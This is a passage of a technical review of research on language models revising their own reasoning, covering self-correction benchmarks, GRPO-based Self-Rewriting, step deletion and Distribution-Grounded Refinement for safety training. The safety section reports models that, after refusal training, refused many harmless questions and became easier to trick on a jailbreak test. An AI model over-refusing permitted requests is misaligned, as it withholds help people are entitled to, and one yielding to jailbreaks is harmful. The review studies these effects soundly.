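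Lee and colleagues conclude that these models can revise but don't identify what needs revising. But the models may simply not have known what the examiners wanted. In either case, a reviser does much better when the prompt specifies the faults to look for. When the models received only half of the checklist items as feedback, they addressed those items but still struggled with the rest. EvolvR's prompt specifies one fault, a mismatch between the analysis and the score. On this evidence, its reviser should correct that fault fairly reliably but miss many others.

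The length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell by 69.7% after the first turn, when it began revising its answers. In one example, about throwing balls into boxes, its first response tries several approaches, but by the third turn it only checks the earlier solution for consistency, finds it "complete and correct" and leaves it unchanged. This resembles ChatGPT's "everything looks good" from 2023.

### Tasks where the answer is easy to check

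RefineBench's models date from 2025 or earlier. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and found more benefit from unaided revision. Their first task was a logic puzzle in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a whole formula comes out true. A solution can be hard to find but is easy to check. After revision, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

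On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku's accuracy barely changed, from 35.0% to 34.5%, because it fixed 12.75% of all the answers and broke 13.25%. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, even though it lost more than three quarters of its originally correct answers. This suggests that the model was guessing again more than correcting mistakes. A model that is right only 11% of the time has few correct answers to lose by guessing again, so its accuracy rises if the share of wrong answers it fixes (f) is more than about an eighth of the share of correct answers it breaks (b).

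Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easily an answer to each kind of reasoning question could be checked. Kinds rated easier to check tended to gain more from revision on average (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match). This is discouraging for rationales about stories, because a model can check true and false values against a formula but has no comparable way to check whether an abrupt ending or an inconsistent name explains a coherence score of 2.

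### Learning when to revise

Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, trained models to decide when revision is worthwhile. Their method, Proactive Self-Refinement, lets a model revise while it is still reasoning. The model can open a marked passage to correct an earlier step, fill a gap or improve its approach, and then continue from there. The earlier step stays in the text, so a reader can see what changed. When a reviser replaces a whole rationale, the reader can see the changes only if someone kept the old version.

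The training uses reinforcement learning with a reward that has three parts, for correct format, for accuracy and for the revision itself. The model first answers the same question several times without revising, which gives an average accuracy score r̄. If r is the score of the answer with revision and ζ is a small margin for noise, then

reward for revision = +1 if r > r̄ + ζ

reward for revision = −1 if r < r̄ − ζ

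reward for revision = −0.5 otherwise

A revision that makes no difference therefore costs the model half a point, which discourages it from tinkering with answers that are already good.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score on ten benchmarks from 60.9 to 69.1 and shortened its output by 41.6%. The older Qwen2.5-7B rose from 55.9 to 61.7, but its output grew by 8.4%. Prompting Qwen3-8B to revise as it went, without training it, lowered its average to 51.4. When the researchers rewarded every revision instead of comparing the results with unrevised answers, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 56.2, hardly better than with no training.

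In Han and colleagues' tests, ordinary Self-Refine raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 60.9 to 65.0, about half the gain from the new method. This contradicts their statement that it made all their models worse. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 80.2 to 73.0 on competition mathematics but rose from 66.3 to 75.8 on commonsense questions, the same kind of question on which GPT-3.5's score fell in 2023.

As a rough check for drift, the researchers also had another model compare 300 outputs before and after revision, and nearly 80% scored above 0.9 out of 1 for consistency of meaning. A high score doesn't rule out a change in the one reason that decided the answer. The training reward doesn't guard against such a change either, for the same reason that a correctness filter doesn't.

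### How many rounds, and how many agents

Additional rounds of revision usually bring smaller gains, and sometimes losses. In *From Implicit Exploration to Structured Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models revise each step of their reasoning using a list of common mistakes. GPT-4o did best with one round per step and GPT-4o mini with two, and both did worse with more. Refinement raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80.2% to 86.2% but lowered that of the weaker Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 58.4%.

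In other experiments, too, most of the benefit came from the first round. In *LUCID* (2026), where a model judges whether steps of reasoning are sound, one round of correction raised accuracy from 84.3% to 85.3% and a second added nothing. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Qwen3-8B did slightly worse in the third round than in the second when every revision automatically replaced the previous text. First-round results were better when a revision replaced the original only if it scored higher. Repeated revision works better on tasks where omissions are easy to see. In Self-Refine's 30-concept task, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, then 46.7, then 49.7.

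Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *MAgICoRe*, call the harm from revising everything excessive refinement. Their system samples several solutions to each problem and has separate scoring models rate them. If the most common answer scores well or clearly leads the others, the system accepts it. The system revises solutions only for the hard problems that remain. On competition mathematics, this selective approach beat the best method without revision by up to 6.4 points, whereas revising every solution could lower accuracy by 5.2 points.

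Adding agents does not remove the need to decide when to revise. Prajapati and Mohite also compared two calls to Qwen2.5-7B, one to answer and one to review, with a pipeline of five roles that restated the task, planned, solved, checked and judged. On 500 GSM8K problems, the two calls scored 86.2%, while the pipeline scored 82.0% and used 7.4 times as much text.

Revision contributed little to this improvement. The first of the two calls already scored 85.4%, and the second fixed five answers and broke one. A single call with a different prompt scored only 75.0%, so most of the apparent improvement came from the wording of the first call's prompt. Prajapati and Mohite recommend self-refinement whenever a model's direct accuracy is below 85%, but their results hardly support this rule.

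### Letting the original stand

The same researchers avoided the 51 broken programs by no longer asking the model to rewrite the function. The second call then fixed two programs and broke none, which raised accuracy from 95.1% to 96.3%. The GSM8K reviews were harmless for a similar reason. They averaged only 39 tokens (words or pieces of words), too short for a full rewrite, so the model was mostly confirming what it had written. A more cautious version for the programming problems let the model reply "CORRECT" if it found no bug, but it skipped the review whenever the first answer contained a complete block of code, so only one of the 164 programs was reviewed and accuracy stayed at 95.1%.

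Letting a model leave its output unchanged helps only if the model can tell when no revision is needed. In a word game that Stav and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved at the same game, so the drop may be specific to this model and task.

A reviewing model may also approve its own draft too easily, since some language models rate their own answers above those of other writers. If a person wrote the original rationale, the same bias would favor the model's rewrite. If the model wrote both versions, this bias doesn't clearly favor either, and other biases, such as a preference for longer text, may determine which one it chooses.

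*Autoreason* (SHL0MS and Hermes Agent, 2026) uses separate judges, rather than the reviser, to decide whether to keep a revision. In each pass, one agent criticizes the current text, another revises it, and a third combines the old and new versions. Three judges, who don't know which version is which, rank the unchanged text, the revision and the combination, giving them 3, 2 and 1 points in order of preference. The unchanged text wins ties, and the process ends when it wins twice in a row. The agents and judges are all language models with no record of earlier passes.

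Ordinary revision did much worse than autoreason with a weak model. After 15 passes of various revision prompts, Claude Haiku 3.5 had cut three texts from 345 words to 102, from 331 to 137 and from 205 to 78. Judges preferred its first drafts to the revised versions. With autoreason, the same texts grew longer, and every judge ranked them first. The harm from ordinary revision may fade in stronger models. On 150 programming problems, Haiku 3.5's score went from 38% to 35% after criticism and revision, while Haiku 4.5's went from 60% to 61%, though both differences are small enough to be chance.

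With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, autoreason went through 50 passes on an open-ended design task without settling, and the unchanged text won only 12% of them. The final document came last in a comparison with four simpler methods. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent had another model check the judges' rankings on this task, and it also kept rating the latest change as an improvement. Each pass could look like progress while the document as a whole got worse, which also happens in repeated rewriting without judges. On a 500-word pitch based on eight fixed facts, autoreason settled after 10 passes and came first, while ordinary criticism and revision produced 932 words.

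Autoreason directly compares the old and new text, which EvolvR's pipeline does not do. But Autoreason's judges choose the version that does the task better, so they would have no grounds to reject a revised rationale that made a stronger case for the same score with entirely different reasons.

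## Self-Rewriting: training a model on its revised reasoning

*Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement* introduces Self-Rewriting, which trains a model to prefer its rewritten reasoning to the reasoning it wrote first, whereas Autoreason revises one document without changing the model. Yao, Huang and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Technology, Zhejiang University and ByteDance released the method in November 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026.

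Self-rewriting is meant to correct four flaws in the long chains of thought that reasoning models produce. A model may spend too long on trivial points (over-thinking), pass too quickly over difficult ones (under-thinking), repeat an idea without adding to it (redundant thinking), or jump between topics (disordered thinking). Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't directly discourage any of these flaws.

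### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. Self-Rewriting builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same question several times, and a program rewards each response, for example with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each response then receives an advantage, which compares it with the rest of its group:

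A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for response i, mean(r) is the group's average reward, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. Training raises the probability of every token in a response if the response's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. PPO, an older method, needs a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

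If a model answers a question eight times and gets six right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. A clear chain of reasoning and a muddled one both receive +0.58 if they end in the right answer.

If all eight answers are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens more often as training goes on. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong and draws others to fill the batch. Yao and colleagues keep the questions the model always gets right and use them to improve its writing.

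### Rewarding the rewritten version

In Self-Rewriting, the model answers a question four times. If any of the four answers is wrong, it answers four more times and GRPO proceeds as usual. If all four are right, the model rewrites each of the four chains of thought. It then receives the question again, followed by a rewritten chain in place of its own reasoning, and continues to a final answer. The GRPO group then has four original responses and four rewritten ones.

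The rewards depend on whether all eight answers are right:

any answer wrong: reward = 1 for each right answer, 0 for each wrong answer

all answers right: reward = 1 for each rewritten response, 0 for each original

When all eight responses are right, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each rewritten response has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each original has −1. Training therefore makes the rewritten chains more likely and the originals less likely. The aim is for the model to reason in the revised way from the start, without a second pass.

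If one of the four rewritten chains leads to a wrong answer, the first rule applies to the whole group. The seven correct responses each get an advantage of about +0.38, and the wrong one gets −2.65. The three successful rewrites get the same advantage as the four originals, so one failure removes the preference for rewriting in that group.

The second rule gives a correct original the same reward as a wrong answer, but the two never appear in the same group. Any reward below 1 would have the same effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If originals received 0.5, the average would be 0.75, the standard deviation 0.25, and the advantages still +1 and −1. Yao and colleagues instead soften the penalty by dividing all advantages in the rewritten groups by 5, which leaves +0.2 and −0.2.

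Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards sets the size of the training update, and that it is largest when the rewards split evenly, as with four 1s and four 0s. Without the division by 5, questions that the model had already mastered would influence its training as strongly as any question could.

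The choice of 0 for the originals also depends on a contested part of GRPO, the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes this step because it weights questions differently by difficulty. A developer who used Self-Rewriting without the division would have to choose the originals' reward carefully, because a reward of 0 would produce advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, while a reward of 0.5 would produce only +0.25 and −0.25.

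Self-Rewriting can replace samples that would have been useful for training, although Yao and colleagues write that it rewrites only samples that would otherwise be useless. Four correct answers don't guarantee that the next four would also be correct. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, four ordinary answers will include at least one mistake about 59% of the time, and GRPO could have learned from that mistake. Rewriting replaces those four answers, and the loss is negligible only for questions the model almost never gets wrong.

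### A prompt without the question or the answer

The rewriting prompt contains the chain of thought and some instructions, but not the question or the correct answer. EvolvR's prompt, by contrast, includes the human score and labels it correct. In Self-Rewriting, the reviser usually sees an answer because the chain contains one, but it isn't told that a program has already confirmed that answer. It is also unlikely to notice a misreading of the question, because it can't see the question.

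Yao and colleagues ask for a clearer, more accurate passage that keeps the same core ideas. If a core idea is wrong, the passage can't both be accurate and keep that idea, and the prompt doesn't specify which aim takes priority.

They also emphasize that they never ask for shorter text. That is true of the short prompt in the main paper, but the full prompt in the appendix also includes instructions to write in the first person, in everyday language, as if thinking out loud. Sentences of reflection are welcome, but if they add no significant new ideas, the model "may simplify or remove them for clarity". This is a mild request to shorten, and it probably explains part of the shortening.

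Early in Qwen3-8B's training, the median rewrite was about half as long as the original. About 10% of the rewrites were longer, so the model was doing more than cutting. The ratio of rewritten to original length also clustered around two values. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model adapts its concision to the problem. It could also mean that the model sometimes edits a chain lightly and sometimes condenses it into a summary, which would carry a greater risk of drift.

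One published example shows a fairly light edit. The problem is to find the final mass when 100 grams of vinegar and 5 grams of baking soda react in a container that traps the gas. In the original chain, the model gets 105 grams from conservation of mass, then expresses doubt about the result several times, repeats the chemical equation and starts discussing molar masses, which aren't needed. The rewritten chain gives the equation once, uses the same conservation argument, and mentions the trapped gas less often.

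In this case, the rewrite keeps the argument for 105 grams but changes the tone, adding "Yep, that's solid" near the end. The doubts it replaced were unnecessary here, but on harder problems a student model can benefit from examples of expressed uncertainty.

### Answering again from the revised text

Unlike EvolvR's reviser, the model in Self-Rewriting writes its final answer after the revised reasoning, so the revision can change the answer. If the rewrite leaves out a necessary step or introduces an error, the new answer may be wrong. When it is, training makes that rewrite less likely.

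This check is easy to pass, however. The vinegar rewrite states several times that the answer is C, so the model only has to copy the letter. EvolvR's confidence test at least hides the final scores. The model has also just answered these questions correctly four times out of four, so it might answer them correctly after a poor argument or none. A right answer shows only that the rewrite didn't mislead the model, not that its reasons were sufficient. To test that, the researchers could have removed the stated answer from each rewritten chain and compared the model's accuracy with and without the remaining text.

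*Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding check. Its model, Qwen-3.8-27B, performs tasks by typing commands into a computer. After a success, the model turns the record of its actions into a plan that lists milestones, useful checks and common pitfalls but omits the finished product. The same model, prompted as a critic, rejects plans that give away the solution. The model then attempts the task again on a clean system, with the plan as private guidance. The researchers keep the new record only if the result passes the task's tests, and they remove the plan before training.

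In this setup, the model has to do the work again, so it can't succeed by copying a letter. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of such tasks, the untrained model solved 57.0% within three attempts. Training on the original records lowered this to 53.4%, while training on the new ones raised it to 74.2%. Some of this difference may come from the amount of data, since the researchers expanded 2,001 original records into 11,094 new ones. The method also requires only that the second attempt succeed, so it may take a different course of action from the original.

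### Shorter reasoning at about the same accuracy

Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 10,000 mathematics questions. They ran each model four times on tests of mathematics, graduate-level science, grade-school science and broad knowledge. The table gives the averages. For the quality score, another model, DeepSeek-V3, rated the reasoning for the four flaws, and the researchers converted its ratings to a scale up to 100.

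| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in length | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.9 | 66.2 | −35% | 65.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.1 | 76.5 | −45% | 67.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 78.8 | −46% | 72.1 | 79.3 |

Self-rewriting reduced Qwen3-8B's average length by 46%, from 4,243 tokens to 2,293. Ordinary GRPO, which also had a limit on response length during training, reduced it by only 8%. Rewriting made training about 10% slower, a small drawback if people will use the model often.

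The gain in accuracy is much less certain. Qwen3-8B's 0.6-point gain comes almost entirely from the graduate-level science test, GPQA Diamond, where its score rose from 55.1 to 57.1. That test has 198 questions, so two points are about four questions. Its score fell from 90.2 to 89.2 on mathematics, the subject it was trained on. The smallest model lost 0.7 points overall and improved on none of the four tests. A safer conclusion is that the models kept roughly the same accuracy with much shorter reasoning.

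When the researchers continued training to 20,000 questions, the reasoning became even shorter, but accuracy declined. The same happened with other methods that reward short answers, although Self-Rewriting was still more accurate than they were at comparable lengths. A developer would therefore need to decide when to stop training.

Yao and colleagues tested their rule for choosing which samples to rewrite by also training Qwen3-8B with rewrites of randomly chosen samples. Rewriting half of the samples gave an accuracy of 77.9 and rewriting all of them gave 77.8, compared with 78.8 under the rule. Random selection probably lowers accuracy because it replaces attempts at hard questions, where the model still needs to learn which answers are right. The result fits the rule's purpose, but a difference of about one point between single training runs is weak evidence.

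Yin and colleagues found a much larger effect when the model learned only from rewritten solutions. Their method trains the model both to match the word-by-word predictions of a copy of itself that can see the verified solution and to learn from its own shortened solutions. With both kinds of training, Qwen3-8B scored 65.97% on competition mathematics, about the same as with the first alone, and its responses were 7.8% shorter. With only the shortened solutions, accuracy fell to 2.36%, from 19.51% before training, even though every solution in the training data had the correct answer. Self-Rewriting avoids this in part because the model continues to practice on harder questions with ordinary rewards.

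### What the judge could see

Self-Rewriting raised the judge's scores for Qwen3-8B by 7.2 points. Shorter reasoning does not fully explain the gain, because TOPS, a competing method that trains on the shortest correct responses, shortened the model's reasoning by 42% but raised its score by only 2.6 points. Self-Rewriting also raised the model's scores from two other judges, by 8.0 points with GPT-4o and 10.3 with Doubao-1.5-Lite.

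The researchers had Qwen3-8B rewrite its reasoning on 1,000 questions from each of two training sets and scored the reasoning before and after rewriting. A higher score means less of the flaw being measured.

| Flaw | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | General knowledge, before | General knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-thinking | 76.3 | 84.0 | 64.4 | 78.8 |
| Under-thinking | 82.0 | 87.3 | 67.8 | 74.0 |
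| Redundant thinking | 67.9 | 82.1 | 60.6 | 80.8 |
| Disordered thinking | 61.6 | 77.1 | 56.2 | 83.4 |

Redundancy and disorder improved most on both sets, probably because the reviser can find repetition and abrupt changes of topic from the text alone. To notice that a chain has neglected a difficult point, the reviser would have to understand what the problem requires, and it hasn't seen the problem.

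It is odd that under-thinking improved at all, since a reviser that typically halves a text has less room to treat the hard parts in depth. The reviser may have filled some gaps, but a judge may also give a tidy text higher marks on every question, including the one about depth.

The judge receives a single passage, without the original chain, the question or the correct answer. It can detect repetition, but not whether the rewrite has lost a reason or gained a new one. Checking the second answer doesn't solve this, since a different argument can lead to the same result. Although the model is prompted to keep the core ideas, Yao and colleagues never test whether it does. The vinegar example suggests that it can, but one example is little evidence of how often it does. A direct test would list the steps on which the original answer depends and look for each of them in the rewrite.

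### Deleting steps instead of rewriting them

A reviser that can only delete text can't introduce new reasons. *LIMOPro* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shortens reasoning this way before using it for fine-tuning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet divides each chain into steps. The system then sorts the steps into four kinds by typical phrases or, where these are missing, by Claude's judgment. Progressive steps carry the solution forward, while the other three kinds check earlier work, try a second method or correct an error. *LIMOPro* keeps every progressive step and considers only the other kinds for deletion.

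To choose among these, they measure how much each step helps a model predict the correct answer. The measure uses perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For an answer of m tokens a₁ to a_m after the reasoning R,

PPL(R) = exp(−(1/m) Σ log p(a_j | R, a₁ … a_(j−1)))

score of a step = log(PPL(R without the step) / PPL(R))

For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the answer's probability. If the probability is 0.9 with the full reasoning and 0.6 without a certain step, that step scores log(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.41. If the probability stays at 0.9 without the step, the score is 0. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct computes the probabilities, and the system deletes a fixed share of the lowest-scoring steps of each kind.

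Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the shortened versions of three datasets. The resulting models scored 0.9 to 6.6 points higher than models trained on the full versions, and their responses were 3% to 41% shorter, depending on the dataset and test. On one dataset, S1K, deleting only about 4% of the text raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 37.9 to 42.1. The score was 36.7 when the researchers instead deleted checks, second methods and corrections at random, and 37.1 when they deleted low-scoring steps of any kind, including progressive ones.

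These comparisons support both parts of the method, but AIME had only 30 problems with eight responses each, so 4.2 points is about ten responses out of 240. Random deletion also shortened the AIME responses by 28%, nearly as much as the 29% from score-based deletion. The scores made more difference on GPQA Diamond, where random deletion shortened responses by 8% and score-based deletion by 41%. Deleting too much lowered accuracy. On another dataset, removing 20% to 30% of the eligible steps gave the best results.

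Deletion is easier to audit than rewriting. The remaining sentences are all the original model's, in their original order, and a program can list exactly what was removed. But deletion can't fix a disordered argument, and it can damage a sound one. Suppose a model calculates 16 for the missing side of a triangle, notices the mistake, corrects it to 13 and uses 13 from then on. The later steps make the final answer easy to predict even without the correction, so the correction may receive a low score. If the system deletes it, the chain goes from 16 to 13 without explanation.

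## Distribution-Grounded Refinement: restating safety reasoning in the model's own words

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Distribution-Grounded Refinement (DGR). Unlike Self-Rewriting, where a model revises its own reasoning, DGR has a model restate safety reasoning that came from another model or from people, so that training on it does less harm to the model's other abilities.

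### The safety tax

Training a model to reason can make it more likely to help with harmful requests, and training it to refuse them can then damage its reasoning. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) measured both effects on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from an ordinary chat model. The chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of test questions, and the reasoning model to 60.4%. After fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, a dataset of 1,000 harmful questions with refusals, the reasoning model gave harmful answers to 0.8%. But its average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the original chat model's 40.8%.

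The loss was smaller with 1,000 examples from SafeChain, a dataset of long rationales written by a version of DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but 30.8% of answers were still harmful. A reasoning model of the same size made by DeepSeek lost only about one point on a science test after training on SafeChain. Huang and colleagues conjectured that safety reasoning does less damage when it resembles what the model already writes.

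### What distribution shift means

Two models may refuse the same request for the same reasons but differ in wording, order and length, so a rationale that is typical of the first can be very unlikely from the second. Fine-tuning the second model on that rationale makes it more likely by adjusting parameters that the model also uses for unrelated tasks, such as mathematics. A less likely rationale needs a larger adjustment, which may also change how the model answers unrelated questions. This change in what the model tends to write is called distribution shift.

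Perplexity, which LIMOPro uses to choose which steps to delete, also gives an idea of how far another model's rationales are from a model's own way of writing. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how predictable safety rationales were to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. Rationales that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the STAR-1 dataset had a perplexity of 7.35, while Qwen3-1.7B's own had a perplexity of 1.55. This means the model gave each token a probability of roughly 14% on average in DeepSeek-R1's rationales and 65% in its own.

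### How DGR restates an example

Each training example has a request x, a rationale r and a response a. The target model, which is the model that will later train on the data, restates the rationale and the response separately:

r′ ~ f_θ(· | r, p_r)

a′ ~ f_θ(· | a, p_a)

Here f_θ is the target model, and p_r and p_a are the two prompts. The standard prompt for rationales describes the model as a safety assistant, gives it the old text, and ends with "Express this reasoning in your own words". The prompt for responses asks the model to express the response naturally. For STAR-1, Xie and colleagues added an instruction to keep the same safety decision and response plan.

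Neither prompt includes the request, so the model can't check whether the rationale describes the request correctly. The model also restates the response without seeing the rationale. This hardly matters for a bare refusal, but if the response includes advice, the restated reasons may no longer match the restated advice.

Two filters then look for failed restatements. The first removes any text that reaches 5,000 tokens without finishing. The second removes text in which the model comments on its task instead of doing it, which it detects with a list of words and phrases such as "rewrite", "paraphrase" and "refusal response". The list also includes "in other words", so the filter would reject a sound restatement that happened to use that phrase. If a text fails either filter, DGR uses the original:

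r\* = r′ if r′ passes both filters, and r otherwise

a\* = a′ if a′ passes both filters, and a otherwise

This keeps every example in the dataset, but it can pair a restated rationale with an original response. Fine-tuning then proceeds as usual on r\* and a\*.

The filters catch runaway and self-commenting text, but they do not compare the restatement with the original, so a fluent rationale that reached the opposite decision would pass.

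### The experiment on s1.1-7B

Xie and colleagues tested DGR on s1.1-7B with three datasets. In DirectRefusal, every rationale is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" STAR-1, by Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), contains DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning about written safety policies, with examples selected using GPT-4o's ratings. In R1-ACT, by In, Kim and colleagues (2025), each rationale contains a description of the problem and an assessment of whether the request is harmful, then either ends or continues toward an answer.

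Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge. It responded safely to an average of 38.3% of requests across three safety tests, and harmfully to 55.1% of the questions in a fourth, BeaverTails. The table compares training on the original data with training on the restated data.

| Dataset and version | Reasoning accuracy | Safe responses, three tests | Harmful responses, BeaverTails |
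|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal, restated | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
| STAR-1, restated | 44.1 | 98.1 | 4.8 |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 98.4 | 40.0 |
| R1-ACT, restated | 42.3 | 98.4 | 39.9 |

Restating the data recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy on DirectRefusal, more than half on R1-ACT and a fifth on STAR-1. All three models still scored 9 to 16 points lower on reasoning than s1.1-7B had before safety training.

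Xie and colleagues describe the safety of the restated versions as comparable or better. This is fair for STAR-1, where harmful responses on BeaverTails fell sharply, but less so for DirectRefusal. When DirectRefusal was restated, safe responses on WildJailbreak, a test whose requests try to trick the model into helping, fell from 98.8% to 91.2%, and unsafe responses rose from 3 to 22 out of 250. The larger s1.1-32B showed the same pattern: restating DirectRefusal raised its reasoning score from 47.0 to 60.1, compared with 68.4 before safety training, but lowered its safe responses on WildJailbreak from 91.6% to 82.0%.

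Some of the lost accuracy may come from refusals or missing answers more than from weaker reasoning. After training on the original R1-ACT, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Guessing would have given about 10%, so the model must often have given no usable answer. R1-ACT's harmful examples end with an empty response, which the model may have learned to imitate. Training on DirectRefusal also made the model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, and it answered 49.8% of them, down from 100% before training.

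### Does distribution shift cause the loss?

Xie and colleagues tested their explanation in two experiments with DirectRefusal. In the first, they trained s1.1-7B on 100, 300 and 600 of the original examples. As the number rose, the model's solutions to mathematics problems became less similar to those it wrote before training, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In the second, they used 600 examples and raised the share restated in the model's own words from none to all. Similarity mostly increased, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

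These results show a correlation, but low similarity may be a result of the damage rather than its cause. The researchers measured similarity on the model's mathematics solutions after training, and a model that has started to refuse or fail such problems will write different solutions. The two experiments also share a condition, training on 600 original examples, which gave 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. Because nominally identical conditions differed by almost 13 points, small differences elsewhere in the curves are weak evidence.

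The second experiment is stronger evidence that restating helps, since the researchers changed the data and held the number of examples fixed, but it doesn't establish why. Restating can also replace one fixed sentence with many different ones, and this variety might itself protect the model. DGR helped most on DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, which repeat fixed phrases, and least on STAR-1, whose long rationales already vary. Having an unrelated model paraphrase the same data would be a useful control, since it would add variety without using the target model's own wording.

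It is also unclear how closely the restated text resembles the model's normal reasoning. The model writes it in reply to a rewriting prompt but is then trained to produce it in reply to the original request, where the same text may be much less likely. In an example that Huang and colleagues print, s1.1-32B starts thinking with "Okay, so someone asked", then hesitates and reconsiders. A STAR-1 rationale about breaking into a gun safe originally had a similar style, but DGR turned it into a formal summary with the headings "Safety Decision" and "Response Plan", which come from the rewriting prompt. Measuring the perplexity of the restated rationales given only the request would show whether they had moved closer to the model's normal reasoning.

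Other work makes a better case that distribution shift can cause a loss. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured the shift with the KL divergence between the model before training (π₀) and after it (π), using inputs from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) log(π₀(y | x) / π(y | x))

The sum runs over possible outputs y, and the result is zero if training has changed nothing. In a small image-recognition problem, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, the researchers calculated which correct labels would produce the smallest shift. A network trained on those labels forgot less of an earlier task than networks trained on other correct labels. This is a direct test because the researchers controlled the shift through their choice of labels. In language models, the divergence accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting.

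Lee and colleagues provide evidence closer to safety reasoning. They had two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and a DeepSeek model, write safety data by the same procedure, then trained each on the other's data. Both lost reasoning ability, Qwen3-1.7B by 22.6 points. Outside safety, *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that models learned more mathematics from human solutions paraphrased by a language model than from the originals.

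Unfamiliar text doesn't always do such damage, however. Qwen3-1.7B found STAR-1's rationales hard to predict, yet its reasoning score barely changed after it trained on them, from 64.9 to 65.0. This training used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters fixed and learns a limited correction to them. If W is one of the model's parameter matrices, LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + cBA

where c is a constant and B and A are much smaller matrices. In the most restricted case, B is a single column and A a single row. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that even this was enough to make reasoning models refuse harmful requests after training on the original DirectRefusal. Their reasoning stayed close to its earlier level. A developer might therefore avoid most of the loss without restating anything.

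Even when training adjusts every parameter, the settings matter. Wang and colleagues trained five models this way on STAR-1 and reported an average reasoning loss of only 1.1%. Xie and colleagues used five times the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and s1.1-7B lost 17 points. The models also differed, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap.

Xie and colleagues also tried a memory-saving form of LoRA. Training on the original DirectRefusal left the model's safety scores unchanged on all three tests, while training on the restated version raised the average to 98.7% and kept reasoning accuracy at 59.2%. They present this as a success for DGR, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman obtained safe models from the original data, so the unchanged scores may be due to unsuitable settings for that run. Distribution shift probably explains part of the safety tax, but these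 experiments don't separate its effect from those of repetitive data and aggressive training.

### What the restatements keep and lose

In the examples that Xie and colleagues print, restating never changes the decision to refuse or help, but it does change some of the surrounding content. The restated rationale about the gun safe still relies on a policy against assisting crime, but no longer cites the section. In a DirectRefusal example about selling marijuana online, the original response recommends selling legal products in general. The restated one adds specific suggestions of e-books, courses and software, and a claim that these can be profitable.

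The changes to R1-ACT are more serious. In and colleagues built each rationale around an explicit judgment before the decision, such as "I think this instruction is harmful because". They found that models could already recognize most harmful requests but often complied anyway, and the judgment is meant to make the model use that knowledge. In one restated example, the rationale opens with the statement that "the request is refused" and then gives much the same reasons, which now read as a justification of the decision. A harmless example about making a homage loses its statement that the instruction is not harmful and becomes a short list of considerations.

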